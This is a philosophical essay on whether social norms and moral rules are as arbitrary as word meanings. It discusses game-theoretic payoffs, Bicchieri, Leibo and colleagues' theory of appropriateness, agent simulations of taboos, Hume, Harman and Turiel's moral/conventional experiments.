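If Ben has the same ranking as Ann, they face a prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story in which the police question two prisoners separately, and each does better by confessing, whatever the other does. Sugden's academics, who swap houses for the summer, are in a similar position. Suppose Ann and Ben swap houses just once. Each can cooperate by looking after the other's house, or defect by leaving it in a mess.

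| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Ann defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ben looks after her house, Ann gets 3 by leaving a mess and 2 by cleaning up. If he leaves a mess, she gets 1 by doing the same and 0 by cleaning up. Each does better by leaving a mess, whatever the other does. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to leave a mess, although both would prefer that they both clean up.

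In a coordination problem, Ann would want to do her part once she expected Ben to do his. Here, the more confident she is that Ben will look after her house, the surer she can be of getting 3 by neglecting his house. A record of past cooperation doesn't remove this temptation. Step 8 of Lewis's argument therefore favours defection, and only step 9 favours cooperation.

Now suppose that anyone who defects suffers a sanction worth 2. It could be a fine, but it could also be gossip among their colleagues. Subtracting 2 from each defector's payoff gives this table:

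| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Ann defects** | 1, 0 | −1, −1 |

If Ben cooperates, Ann now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. If he defects, she gets 0 by cooperating and −1 by defecting. Cooperating is better for her in either case. The same is true for Ben, so mutual cooperation is now the only equilibrium.

Any sanction greater than 1 would have had this effect, because defecting gains a person exactly 1 whatever the other does. But defectors also have to expect the sanction. If a defector has a probability *q* of suffering the sanction of 2, the average loss from it is 2*q*, which is more than 1 only if *q* is more than one half. A sanction of this size is therefore not enough when defectors usually escape it.

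Someone also has to impose the sanction, and here self-interest fails again. Suppose Ben would lose half a point, in time and awkwardness, by telling their colleagues about the mess. By then the summer is over, and telling them won't clean his house. If he cares only about his own payoff and doesn't expect to deal with Ann again, he will say nothing. Ann can foresee this, so she has nothing to fear. The sanction works only if some people are willing to disapprove when they gain nothing by it.

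Self-interest can give people a reason to cooperate if they expect to meet again. Suppose that after each summer there is a 75 per cent chance of another exchange, and that if either of them ever leaves a mess, both will do so from then on. They can expect four summers on average, including the first. Ann would get 2 points a summer by cooperating throughout, for a total of 8. If she left a mess in the first summer, she would get 3 points then and 1 in each of the other three, for a total of 6. But if the chance of another exchange were only 25 per cent, she would do better by leaving a mess at once, with about 3.3 points instead of 2.7. Strangers who are unlikely to meet again therefore need a reason besides self-interest to cooperate.

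### Conventions and social norms

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, in *The Emergence of Norms* (1977), distinguished norms that help people coordinate from norms that solve prisoner's dilemmas. Cristina Bicchieri based her theory of social norms in *The Grammar of Society* (2006) on a similar contrast. A convention helps people choose between equilibria that already exist, so following it never goes against their self-interest, whereas following a social norm, such as the norm against taking other people's belongings, often does. According to Bicchieri, a social norm changes what people gain from each choice, and so turns a game in which their interests partly conflict into a coordination game.

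The sanction in the second table doesn't quite do this, because it makes cooperation the best choice whatever the other person does and so leaves Ann and Ben nothing to coordinate. A sense of guilt might affect only someone who left a mess when the other person cooperated. If guilt lowered that person's payoff by 2, Ann and Ben would each get 2 if both cooperated and 1 if both left a mess. If only one left a mess, that person would get 1 and the other 0. These are the payoffs of the stag hunt. Each would now want to cooperate if the other did, but they would still need to trust each other.

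Bicchieri defines a social norm in terms of conditional preferences of this sort. In Valković's summary, a norm requires that enough people know a rule exists and prefer to follow it if they believe two things. The first is that enough others follow the rule, which Bicchieri calls an empirical expectation. The second is that enough others expect them to follow it, and perhaps will punish them if they don't, which she calls a normative expectation. For a convention, the empirical expectation is enough.

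On this definition, people can have a norm that they don't follow. Guests in Gilbert's social circle might all be willing to send thank-you notes if they thought most others sent them and expected the same of them, but have stopped because they no longer think so. Bicchieri could say that the norm still exists but nobody is following it. Southwood and Eriksson would go further, since they think people can accept a norm even if there are no conditions under which they want to follow it.

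Bicchieri allows that conventions can become social norms. People blame a reckless driver because breaking the rules of the road endangers others. They may also come to value a custom for itself, as happened with table manners and with foot-binding in China. She thinks people then regard one another's expectations as legitimate, and that some will conform for this reason alone, not because they fear punishment or personally believe in the rule. Valković replies that this is just another way of caring about other people. Valković also doubts that the line between conventions and social norms is as clear as Bicchieri suggests, because drivers already want one another to keep right and have reason to object if someone doesn't.

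In *What are social norms?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2026) argue that expectations are not enough to make a social norm, whatever people think of those expectations. People have to create the norm by showing one another that they support it, often without words, much as they make a law by voting or a contract by signing. On this view, the friends at Imelda's Inn could expect one another at lunch every Friday for years without having a norm. They would create one if they started frowning at those who had missed a lunch, and those who had missed it accepted the rebuke. These friends dislike obligations, so they would probably then stop coming.

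## The argument that appropriateness is as arbitrary as word meaning

The friends at Imelda's Inn would create a norm if they began to frown at absentees and the absentees accepted it. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), most of them at the AI company Google DeepMind, also give disapproval a central role in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They argue that conduct among strangers is appropriate when people across a society customarily approve of it or disapprove of the alternative. Citing Lewis, they compare appropriateness with the meanings of words and conclude that appropriateness is "arbitrary in this same sense".

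Their argument is about which behaviour counts as appropriate, not what the word "appropriate" means. People could change the word without changing the behaviour, as with the chin flick.

### From words to conduct

Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. If enough people treat a word as having a certain meaning, it has that meaning.
2. They could have given the word another meaning while everything else stayed the same. All that matters is that they agree.
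3. Similarly, if a community treats a behaviour as inappropriate, it is inappropriate, and it would stop being so if people stopped treating it that way.
4. The community could have settled on a different standard, all else being equal. What matters is that people share one.
5. So people in some culture or other could deem almost any behaviour appropriate or inappropriate.

Leibo and colleagues add that one person alone cannot change such a standard, just as one person cannot change the meaning of a word. Everyone could change it by switching at once, but large groups seldom manage this, so arbitrary standards can last a long time.

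Most of their examples are choices that seem to have no practical consequences, such as what colour to wear to a funeral. Mourners in much of Europe wear black, while white is traditional in parts of Asia. Either colour can signal mourning as long as other people understand it, so choosing between them is much like choosing between "dog" and "chien".

They also discuss slurs. A slur may have a harmless literal meaning, and it is an accident of history that people use this particular word as an insult, but that doesn't make using it any less serious. The example shows that something arbitrary can matter a great deal. However, only the choice of word is arbitrary. People could easily have expressed their contempt for a group with a different word, and little else would have changed. Without that contempt, there would have been no slur, and people would probably have treated the group differently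 in many other ways.

One example is a seventeenth-century dispute over how to make the sign of the cross. The Russian Orthodox Church replaced its two-fingered sign with the three-fingered one that Greek Christians used, and dissenters known as the Old Believers accepted persecution rather than conform. Leibo and colleagues cite this conflict as evidence that people will fight and die over differences that have no material effect.

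Either way of making the sign of the cross could clearly last as a custom, since the Greeks had long used three fingers and Old Believers still use two. Swedish drivers kept right once they expected one another to, as drivers do in Lewis's account, but the Old Believers went on using two fingers after most Russians began to use three, because they thought the new sign was wrong. A custom can therefore have a workable alternative that its followers would refuse to adopt even if everyone around them adopted it.

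### How disapproval makes a norm

Leibo and colleagues follow Millikan in defining a convention as a pattern that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. They define a sanction as anything people say or do that conveys social approval or disapproval. They call a behaviour normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative, and this pattern extends across a large group of people who are mostly strangers. A family's rule about washing your hands when you come home is too local to count.

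They make these definitions exact by imagining changes to a person's memories. Let *m* be Ann's memories, and let *m*′ be the same memories edited so that everyone she has seen in black at a funeral was in white instead. Ann is sensitive to the convention if two things are true:

P(black | *m*′) < P(black | *m*)

P(black | *m*′) < P(white | *m*′)

Here P(black | *m*) is the probability that she will wear black to a funeral, given her memories. After her memories are edited, she is less likely to wear black than before, and less likely to wear black than white. In the paper's example, someone whose memories of "hello" all became memories of "duck duck duck" would start greeting people with "duck duck duck".

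Sanctions work in a similar way. If we add a memory of mourners frowning at a red dress, Ann becomes less likely to wear red. She need not have worn or even seen the dress, because she can learn from gossip. When someone tells a friend that the prime minister has behaved inappropriately, the friend learns how people expect a prime minister to behave, even though the prime minister hears nothing.

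A behaviour can be a convention, a norm or both. Driving on the correct side of the road is both. Making nuts to fit the usual size of bolt is a convention that doesn't depend on disapproval, because a nut of the wrong size is useless. Skilful woodworking can be a norm without being a convention, since people praise it but copy it partly because it makes furniture that holds together.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* to explain why norms are arbitrary. Precedent can sustain many different patterns, including many patterns of disapproval. Whatever conduct people customarily disapprove of becomes inappropriate, so norms are arbitrary because conventions are.

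This makes norms arbitrary partly by definition. The 2024 paper does not count anything as a convention if people reproduce it mainly because it works. Suppose villagers scold anyone who washes clothes in the drinking water. If they scold mainly because dirty water makes them ill, their scolding is not a convention in this sense, so the rule against washing there is not a norm, although most people would call it a sensible one.

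Leibo and colleagues could reply that most villagers learn what to scold from other villagers and never investigate the reasons. This is probably true, but a practice learned from precedent need not be arbitrary. The 2026 paper itself describes a study of expert bow makers among the Hadza, who hunt for most of their meat. Many said they designed their bows as they did because it was the Hadza way, and they did not understand some of the trade-offs. They were following precedent, but their ancestors could not have settled on just any shape, because many shapes would not have worked for hunting.

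### When all else is not equal

The comparison with words depends on the phrase "all else being equal" in step 4. If English speakers had swapped the words "dog" and "cat", people would have understood one another just as well. Some standards of conduct are like this, but others have effects that don't depend on whether people share them.

| What people could have changed | What else would have changed |
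|---|---|
| The word for dogs | Almost nothing |
| The colour of funeral clothes | Little, apart from cost and comfort |
| The story about why nobody should eat a poisonous plant | Little, as long as people believed it |
| Which plant nobody should eat | People might have eaten the poisonous one |
| Whether to disapprove of attacks on strangers | More strangers might have been hurt |

With words, almost all that matters is that people agree on what they mean, but with rules about food or violence, it also matters which rules people agree on.

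This weakens the comparison with words more than it weakens the conclusion. Lewis's condition requires only that people would have kept to the alternatives, not that the alternatives are equally good, and disapproval can keep people to some very bad rules. As in the house swap, a person does better to follow a rule, whatever it is about, if the average penalty for breaking it is greater than what they lose by following it.

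Suppose that anyone who breaks a rule has an even chance of a sanction of 2, so the average penalty is 1. This is enough to keep people in black at funerals if wearing black is a burden of 0.1. It is not enough to make them eat a berry if the resulting illness is a harm of 3, but a sanction greater than 6 would be. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) draw on earlier work by Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd to conclude, similarly, that group enforcement can stabilize almost any arbitrary rule.

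Real customs also show that approval can outweigh unpleasant effects. The chemical that makes chillies hot activates pain receptors, and plants evolved it as a defence against mammals. Most other mammals avoid it, but people in some cultures have learned to prefer food that contains it. Leibo and colleagues take this as evidence that social approval easily overrides most innate tastes.

But a harmful rule keeps harming the people who follow it, and someone has to keep imposing stronger sanctions than a harmless rule would need. If a village required everyone to eat a deadly berry, the rule would kill the people needed to enforce it. Similarly, according to the 2024 paper, customs are mostly well suited to local conditions because groups with better customs tend to do better than other groups. People may avoid a poisonous plant because they think it is sacred to the gods. They could have told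 a different story about it, but which plants they need to avoid is not arbitrary.

The phrase "almost any behaviour" in step 5 is therefore too strong if the claim is that the standard would last. People could perhaps approve of almost anything for a while. Fewer standards could have sustained themselves, though many wasteful, unfair or cruel ones could have.

### What people accept and what is acceptable

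Step 3 is true if "inappropriate" describes what a community treats as inappropriate. Leibo and colleagues use the word this way, and they deny that appropriate conduct is always morally good. They point out that people once considered slavery appropriate. They also cite research finding that people ask women more often than men to do necessary but unrewarding tasks at work, and that women more often agree. Everyone involved may find this arrangement appropriate, even though it is unfair.

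However, people also use "inappropriate" to criticize what everyone around them accepts. Suppose that managers in Ben's office read their employees' private letters, and Ben says this is inappropriate. He knows that all his colleagues accept it, and he means that they shouldn't. If step 3 applied to this use of the word, Ben would be wrong simply because his colleagues disagreed with him.

A suggestion about moral language in the 2024 paper makes this difficulty worse. Leibo and colleagues think that someone who calls an action moral is asserting that the community approves of it, and is thereby encouraging people to do it. On this view, if Ben calls it immoral to read private letters, he is saying something false about his office. Leibo and colleagues could answer that he is trying to start a new pattern of disapproval. That may describe what he is doing well, but it doesn't settle whether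 his colleagues ought to join him.

The conclusion in step 5 avoids this problem because it is about what people could deem appropriate. To show that almost any behaviour could be justified, one would also have to show that a community's approval is enough to justify it, and the comparison with words doesn't show that.

### From "arbitrary" to "largely arbitrary"

The 2024 paper lists "Appropriateness is arbitrary" among the facts that a theory of appropriateness has to explain. In the corresponding list from 2026, Leibo and colleagues describe norms as "largely arbitrary in content", and a few pages later as "often arbitrary". They keep the comparison with "dog" and the example of wearing black at funerals, and add shaking hands and eating with the right hand. But the passage no longer includes the claim that people somewhere could approve of almost any behaviour.

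Leibo and colleagues had already called appropriateness "often arbitrary" in the introduction to their 2024 paper, so this is less of a retreat than it seems. They also allowed that a society might struggle to survive without norms that limit harm and promote equality, but declined to say whether such norms are universal. In 2026 they say more definitely that norms critical for cooperation are probably not arbitrary. They still think that the way norms arise and persist does little to constrain what the norms require.

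The later paper also allows that a norm with an arbitrary origin can be useful. For example, a religious rule about food or washing may have lasted because it happened to protect people from disease, long before anyone knew why. Such a rule may be arbitrary in Burge's sense, since it began by historical accident, but it may not be arbitrary in Lewis's sense. If it lasted because it kept people healthy, a rule that made them ill would not have lasted in the same way.

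It is hard to see how anyone could check whether norms are "largely" arbitrary, because the answer depends on how we count them. We could count one norm against violence or a separate norm against each kind of injury, and we could count table manners as one norm or a hundred. The claim is more convincing about the details of norms than about their purposes. For example, many societies have some way for mourners to show respect, but the colour of their clothes could easily have been different.

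Both papers distinguish being arbitrary from being unimportant. In 2024 Leibo and colleagues, citing Vanderschraaf, wrote that people may greatly prefer one arbitrary standard to another. They added that an arbitrary standard can be inefficient, as when politeness requires long conversations about trivial things, and that it can favour whichever group had more power when the standard arose.

### Borrowing from Lewis without his explanation

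The 2024 paper cites Lewis for the claim that a word could have had another meaning while everything else stayed the same. But it takes its definition of convention from Millikan, and the 2026 paper lists Lewis among the rational-choice theorists whose approach Leibo and colleagues want to replace.

They object mainly that rational-choice theories require someone to decide in advance what people want. In the driving game, for instance, we had to assume the drivers' payoffs. Small changes to payoffs can alter a theory's predictions, and for real situations it is often unclear which payoffs to use. Such theories also treat preferences as fixed, although people acquire many of their preferences from the society they live in.

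Leibo and colleagues model a person as something like a large language model, trained on the language and customs of a culture. The person acts by completing a pattern, in effect working out what someone like them would usually do in that situation. On this view, even carefully calculating costs and benefits is a habit that some communities teach and reward. Leibo and colleagues argue that their theory is simpler because it needs only pattern completion, whereas a rational-choice theory needs both a drive to maximize and an account of what people maximize.

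The theory is probably not simpler overall, because a model trained on a whole culture's writing starts with a great deal of information about what people want and do. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that they have less to say about where culture came from. Lewis's account is more useful on that question, since it can apply to creatures with no language or customs. His final definition also contains no numerical payoffs, though it still relies on people's preferences.

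The argument about arbitrariness requires only some explanation of what keeps conventions going on which the alternative would also have lasted. Precedent provides one, so the argument doesn't depend on Lewis's explanation. On Millikan's definition, every convention has an alternative, because copying a pattern means that a different original would have led to a different copy. On Lewis's definition, we also have to check that people would have wanted to keep to the alternative once others did.

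Leibo and colleagues come close to Lewis's explanation in the 2024 discussion of arbitrariness, where they write that a norm can last a long time if people who depart from it create incentives that restore it. Such a norm is also an equilibrium. People use words in their usual sense mainly because they want to be understood, but they follow many norms because others would disapprove if they didn't. Ann would still say "dog" when she wanted to talk about dogs even if nobody ever frowned at a mistake, but she might well wear red to a funeral if nobody minded what colour she wore.

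Words and norms are therefore arbitrary in the same sense only up to a point. Both can have alternatives that would have sustained themselves, but the motives that sustain them may differ, which affects how easily they change. Speakers usually have little reason to resist a new word once everyone understands it, whereas the Old Believers had a reason to reject crossing themselves with three fingers regardless of what other people did.

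### Rules that seem to have no point

If many norms have no material consequences, it is puzzling that people enforce them. Perhaps pointless rules help people enforce useful ones. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) distinguishes "important" rules, such as speed limits, which directly benefit other people when obeyed, from "silly" rules, which don't. It presents a mathematical model of groups that rely on their members to punish violations voluntarily. In this model, groups with more silly rules do better if those rules impose no burden.

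The advantage comes from information. Suppose a newcomer wants to know whether people in a village punish those who break its rules. If the village has one important rule, which someone breaks every 50 days on average, she may have to wait a long time. If it also has nine silly rules that people break equally often, she will see a violation about every five days. By watching how her neighbours react when someone wears the wrong hat, she can learn whether they are likely to protect her from theft.

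In 2022 Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Leibo, tested a related idea in a computer simulation, described in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. Software agents foraged for berries and learned by trial and error. One kind of berry was poisonous, but its effects were delayed, so the agents had difficulty connecting the illness with what they had eaten. They learned to avoid the poisonous berries better when eating them was taboo and other agents punished them for it, because the punishment came sooner than the illness and was easier to learn from.

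The researchers then added a second taboo, on a harmless berry. Avoiding this berry had no benefit in itself, but the taboo further improved the group's results because it gave the agents more practice in punishing violations. Once they had learned to punish reliably, other agents learned to comply.

The important taboo in the simulation had to apply to the poisonous berry. The silly taboo was arbitrary, because a taboo on any other harmless berry would have given the agents the same practice. So a rule can be useful even when there is no reason for what it forbids, as long as what it forbids doesn't matter much. A taboo on the only nourishing berry, by contrast, would have deprived the agents of food.

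Some pointless rules may serve this function, but this isn't evidence that real customs exist because of it. The researchers chose both taboos, so the simulation doesn't show that a group would invent a silly rule by itself. Silly rules can also do great harm, as the Russian dispute shows. Leibo and colleagues mention that following a pointless rule may also show loyalty to a group. This seems to explain the Old Believers better, since a sign that anyone would make for practical reasons wouldn't have shown their loyalty.

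The simulation suggests that practice in enforcing one rule can help people enforce another. A later experiment with human participants, *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026), examined whether people who watch others punish certain violations learn general rules of enforcement that they can apply to new violations. As its title indicates, people adjust how they punish after watching others. This makes it more plausible that enforcing trivial rules could teach people to enforce serious ones, but it doesn't show that trivial rules make a society better off.

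Wynn and colleagues tested whether language models can learn silly rules. They added a newcomer to a small community of models that discussed difficult exam questions. The established members followed a hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". If the newcomer broke the rule, they replied only "No response" instead of sharing their reasoning. The newcomer had an incentive to learn the rule because it answered more questions correctly with the others' help.

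The researchers used 48 such rules. Newcomers that had only a record of their last ten discussions mostly failed to learn them, even when they ran on a much stronger model. Adding a component designed to look for norms helped considerably, but results still varied widely between rules. The newcomers also copied harmless habits that nobody enforced, such as using the meaningless word "velmish", and kept doing so when the researchers penalized them for it.

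These results are awkward for a theory that models people as language models. Leibo and colleagues conjecture that newcomers to a group will adopt its norms, and their definition of a norm depends on the difference between what people merely do and what they disapprove of. The newcomers here often failed to notice this difference. But the conjecture assumes that newcomers share much of the group's culture and already understand which actions express disapproval, and "No response." is an unusually unclear way to express it.

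### Chatbots and critics

Leibo and colleagues infer that AI systems should not all follow a single standard of appropriate behaviour. A chatbot that helps comedians should be able to swear, while one that teaches small children should not. They recommend letting communities adapt AI systems to their own norms, partly by having the systems learn from users' approval and disapproval. But in their example, the standards should differ because comedians and small children have different needs, not because the standards are arbitrary. Arbitrariness supports the narrower point that a system has to learn some customs from the people who have them, since it can't work out from general principles what colour people wear to funerals.

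The comparison between norms and words has attracted little direct criticism in print, but two objections to similar ideas also apply to it. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that machines trained on a society's norms may perpetuate outdated ones, for instance by learning about parenting from old children's stories. The second objection comes from a commentary on the work of the psychologist Cecilia Heyes. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes suggests that much enforcement is simple, in that people feel comfortable with familiar behaviour and uncomfortable with unfamiliar behaviour, and are friendly or unfriendly accordingly. The commentary replies that disliking someone's behaviour is different from judging it inappropriate. One mourner might frown at a red dress because it startled her, and another because she thought the wearer had failed to show respect. Leibo and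 colleagues count both frowns as sanctions if they convey disapproval, but only the second mourner thinks the wearer has done something wrong.

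## Arbitrary customs and moral requirements

A mourner may think it disrespectful to wear red to a funeral and still know that red could just as well have been the custom. If the colour is arbitrary, the duty to show respect might be arbitrary too.

### Hume on property and justice

Hume thought that only some moral requirements depend on convention. In the *Treatise*, he observes that parents care for their children without any convention, and he calls such virtues natural. He calls justice, which for him is mainly respect for property, an artificial virtue. Goods are scarce, anyone can carry them off, and people care more about their families and friends than about strangers. Everyone therefore gains if people leave one another's possessions alone, and each person does so on the understanding that the others will too. Hume believed that people had no idea of property or injustice until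 they had this convention.

He added that the rules of justice are artificial but "not arbitrary", because people plainly cannot do without them. Many particular rules of property are still arbitrary in Lewis's sense. Suppose Ann's apple tree drops its fruit in Ben's garden. Their village could give the apples to the owner of the tree or to the owner of the ground, and people would follow either rule once they expected others to. But a rule that anyone may take anything would defeat the purpose of the convention, which is to make people's possessions secure.

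Hume also held that self-interest first leads people to adopt the rules of justice, while sympathy with the public interest leads them to think it wrong to break those rules. He regarded sympathy as part of human nature, so on his account morality as a whole does not rest on convention.

### Harman's relativism

The American philosopher Gilbert Harman went further and held that moral truths result from social conventions and are true only relative to them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One society may regard killing infants as horrific while another regards it as routine and necessary. Harman compared morality with motion. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the train but moving relative to the ground, and there is no further fact about whether he is really moving. Harman thought an act can likewise be wrong relative to one moral framework but not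 another, and that nothing is wrong independently of any framework.

Relativism doesn't follow just because a fact depends on convention, since conventions of property can make it simply true that Ann owns her house. Harman needed a separate argument, so he argued that relativism best explains why moral codes differ so deeply. But people have also differed deeply about the age of the Earth, and we explain that by saying some of them were wrong.

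### A replacement for the ban on murder

Many people who accept that table manners are conventional would hesitate to say the same about the rule against murder. Verbeek presents this objection as a challenge to name an alternative rule. English speakers could have used a different word for cats, but it is hard to think of a rule that could replace the ban on murder and work as well.

Part of Verbeek's answer is that conventions can have worse alternatives as well as equally good ones. A 26-syllable word for a cat would be an inferior convention, but still a convention. He also points out that the ban on murder leaves people to settle who counts as innocent, whether the ban covers voluntary euthanasia, and whether it applies to rulers, who were reportedly exempt in some societies. According to *What is a convention?* (2010), a review of Marmor's book on the subject, his definition of convention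 similarly makes morality more conventional than people had thought. The reviewer considers this a fault and complains that Marmor conflates norms and conventions.

The open questions about murder show that people can draw its boundary in different places, but not that every boundary is equally good. A rule against murder that exempts rulers, for example, doesn't protect the people they kill.

### Two farmers and their amends

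Verbeek's most convincing case of a moral rule with real alternatives comes from Hume, who describes two neighbours whose corn ripens on different days. Each needs the other's help with the harvest, but neither trusts the other to return the favour, so both lose their crops. Verbeek treats this as a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the house swap. Each farmer gets 2 a year if both help, 1 if neither does, and 0 if he helps but his neighbour doesn't.

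Following Sugden, Verbeek describes a rule of mutual help that allows for mistakes. If Ann fails to help one year, she loses her good standing. To regain it, she must help Ben the next year while he does nothing for her. A different rule could require two or three years of amends.

Suppose again that there is a 75 per cent chance of another harvest together after each one. If Ann refuses to make amends, neither will help again, and she can expect a total of 4 from four harvests worth 1 each. If she makes amends for one year, she gets 0 that year and then has a 75 per cent chance of returning to mutual help, which is worth 8 on average, so she can expect 6. Two years of amends would leave her with 4.5, which is still more than 4. Three years would leave her with about 3.4, so she would do better to refuse. With these numbers, the farmers could keep to a rule that requires one or two years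 of amends, but not three.

The length of the amends is therefore arbitrary within limits. A practice of never helping would also sustain itself, because a farmer who expects no help does best to give none. This practice would fail Lewis's requirement that everyone prefer that the last person conform too, since Ben would welcome Ann's help, but it meets Verbeek's looser definition. Farmers who never helped would get half as much as farmers who always helped.

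In a region of blood feuds, a family that disarmed alone might not survive, so feuding could last as long as peace does elsewhere. A rule against killing can therefore have a self-sustaining alternative and still be the only acceptable one of the two.

Verbeek also considers whether people might settle on peace because it stands out morally as the outcome in which nobody gets hurt. This would explain why so many societies forbid murder, but he sees that it creates a dilemma. If the harm of killing already gives people a reason not to kill, they have that reason without any convention. If it gives them none, the convention against killing is an accident, and people could have had a different one. The first option seems right. A hermit who meets a stranger in the woods shares no conventions with him but still has a reason not to kill him.

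### If the teacher said it was all right

In the 1970s the American psychologist Elliot Turiel began to investigate whether people distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. In the experiments he and his followers developed, a researcher describes a child who, for example, hits another child or talks in class without permission. The researcher then asks whether the act was wrong, how serious it was, whether it would be all right if the teacher said there was no rule against it, whether it would be wrong elsewhere, and why.

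Studies typically find that even young children treat moral and conventional rules differently. According to *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction*, which cites more than 100 studies in this tradition, three-year-olds say that hitting is wrong even if a teacher allows it, because it hurts, but children accept calling a teacher by her first name if she agrees. *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions* describes research in which three-year-olds enforced moral rules on everyone but conventional rules only on members of their own group.

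Turiel's followers concluded that people everywhere treat rules about harm, justice and rights as serious, general and independent of authority, and other rules as local and open to change. *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (Kelly, Stich and colleagues, 2007) reviews several studies that cast doubt on this. Poorer people in Brazil and the United States judged it a serious moral offence to clean a toilet with the national flag, even in private. When children in traditional Arab villages in Israel were asked about calling a teacher by his first name, they gave most of the answers that are supposed to mark a rule as moral. American children did the same for disgusting breaches of etiquette.

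A defender of Turiel could say that these people see harm where the researchers see none. Royzman et al. (2011) report some support for this from an earlier study, in which beliefs about harm, broadly understood, best predicted whether people treated spitting at a dinner table as a moral matter.

Kelly and colleagues therefore tested the other half of the claim, that people treat rules against harm as independent of authority. They noticed that earlier researchers had asked almost entirely about schoolyard harm, even when the participants were imprisoned murderers. In an online survey of 1,635 adults, they added cases such as a teacher who spanks a violent pupil and a sergeant who roughs up trainee commandos during mock interrogations. Each person judged one case twice, once with the act prohibited and once with it allowed.

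| Act | Said it was OK when prohibited | Said it was OK when not prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Spanking a pupil | 5% | 44% |
| Abusing trainee commandos | 9% | 58% |
| Hitting | 14% | 52% |
| Whipping | 6% | 22% |
| Abusing prisoners | 1% | 15% |
| Pulling hair | 4% | 14% |

Time and place also affected people's judgments. Many accepted the whipping of a drunken sailor if it happened 300 years ago, but not if it happened in 2004. Eating parts of dead relatives at a funeral was acceptable to 74 per cent when foreigners did it, but to only 56 per cent when a group in California did.

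These results refute the claim that harm always leads people to treat a rule as fixed. They don't show that people treat all rules against harm as matters of authority, since 86 per cent still rejected pulling hair when nobody had prohibited it. Some of the change may also come from people objecting to disobedience. Someone who sees nothing wrong with spanking could still object when a teacher breaks the law by spanking a pupil.

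More recent evidence raises doubt about whether the youngest children distinguish moral requirements from customs. Yucel, Brence and Vaish (2026), in *No Fair!*, asked 30 American four-year-olds whether acts they had called bad would be okay if their teacher allowed them. The children answered "not okay" about 70 per cent of the time for acts such as hitting and about 64 per cent of the time for acts such as wearing pyjamas to school. The difference was not statistically reliable, though a study of 30 children could have missed a modest one. The children did rate hitting as worse than wearing pyjamas, so they may have grasped that some acts are more serious before they understood which rules a teacher can change.

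Even if Turiel was right about how people think, his question about authority does not identify conventions in Lewis's sense. A teacher can allow pyjamas, but she can't make "dog" mean cat by giving permission, because the meaning of "dog" depends on what English speakers in general do. People's answers to the question also show only what they believe about a rule. Orthodox Jewish children in one study regarded several religious rules as independent of authority, but a psychologist can't tell from their answers whether those rules are binding.

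### The reason behind a judgement

In *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2011), the philosopher Nicholas Southwood proposes a different way of telling moral judgements from conventional ones. He argues that they differ in how social practices help to ground them, and he rejects attempts to distinguish them by the form or content of the principles involved. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, explains this as a difference in what the speaker thinks justifies the judgement. The grounds of a conventional judgement necessarily include some social practice, while those of a moral judgement include one only indirectly, if at all.

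Suppose Ann says that Ben shouldn't wear red to a funeral. Her judgement is conventional if her basic reason is that people here don't wear red to funerals, and moral if her basic reason is that he would hurt the widow. In the second case, wearing red would hurt the widow only because it breaks the custom, and Ann cares about the custom only because of that hurt.

Southwood's proposal explains why two people can agree on a rule while only one of them treats it as a moral matter. It can also count an objection to washing a toilet with the flag as moral, even if the objector mentions no harm, as long as a social practice isn't the basic reason for the objection. But the proposal classifies judgements without establishing which are correct. If someone believes that marrying outside one's caste is wrong whatever anybody's customs are, that counts as a moral judgement, but it can still be mistaken.

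### Hats on and hats off

When Ann objects to the red dress because it would hurt the widow, she combines a local custom with a principle that doesn't depend on it. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), used the name parametric universalism for the view that the same moral principles apply everywhere but require different acts in different conditions. For example, to tell the truth about having a dog, someone must use the word "dog" with English speakers and "ci" with Welsh speakers.

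Suppose a principle requires visitors to a place of worship to show respect in a way the worshippers will recognize. Men customarily do this by taking their hats off in a church and covering their heads in a synagogue.

| | In a church | In a synagogue |
|---|---|---|
| **A man takes his hat off** | He shows respect | He seems disrespectful |
| **A man keeps his hat on** | He seems disrespectful | He shows respect |

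A man who took his hat off in both the church and the synagogue would satisfy the principle only in the church. If Christians and Jews had developed the opposite customs, the same principle would have required him to cover his head in the church and bare it in the synagogue. The gesture is therefore arbitrary in Lewis's sense, but the principle is not, because it is the same under either set of customs.

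Sarah Buss and Cheshire Calhoun give similar accounts of manners in general. In "Appearing Respectful" (1999), Buss argues that manners do more than help people get along. Politeness directly acknowledges another person's dignity, so we can fail to respect people just by being rude to them. In "The Virtue of Civility" (2000), Calhoun argues that civility consists in communicating respect, which requires signs that other people understand. If a man keeps his hat on in church as a private token of respect, other people won't understand what he means, just as they wouldn't understand Hermogenes's man who calls horses "man".

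Some gestures are poor ways to show respect, however widely people understand them. If a custom required servants to crawl past their employers, everyone might recognize the crawling as a sign of respect, but it would degrade the servants.

Harman could accept everything said about the hats and reply that the duty to show respect holds only relative to moral frameworks that include it. Parametric universalism shows that a difference in customs is poor evidence of a difference in principles, but it doesn't refute him, because it describes how fixed principles would work without proving that any exist. The two views differ more clearly on slavery. A parametric universalist can say that slavery was wrong even where nearly everyone approved of it, because their approval didn't change what slavery did to the slaves.

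### Customs that a visitor never chose

An atheist who visits a church never agreed to its rule about hats. If the pews are full, he has an ordinary reason to take his hat off, which is to avoid upsetting people. It is less clear whether he has any reason to take it off if the church is empty and nobody will ever know.

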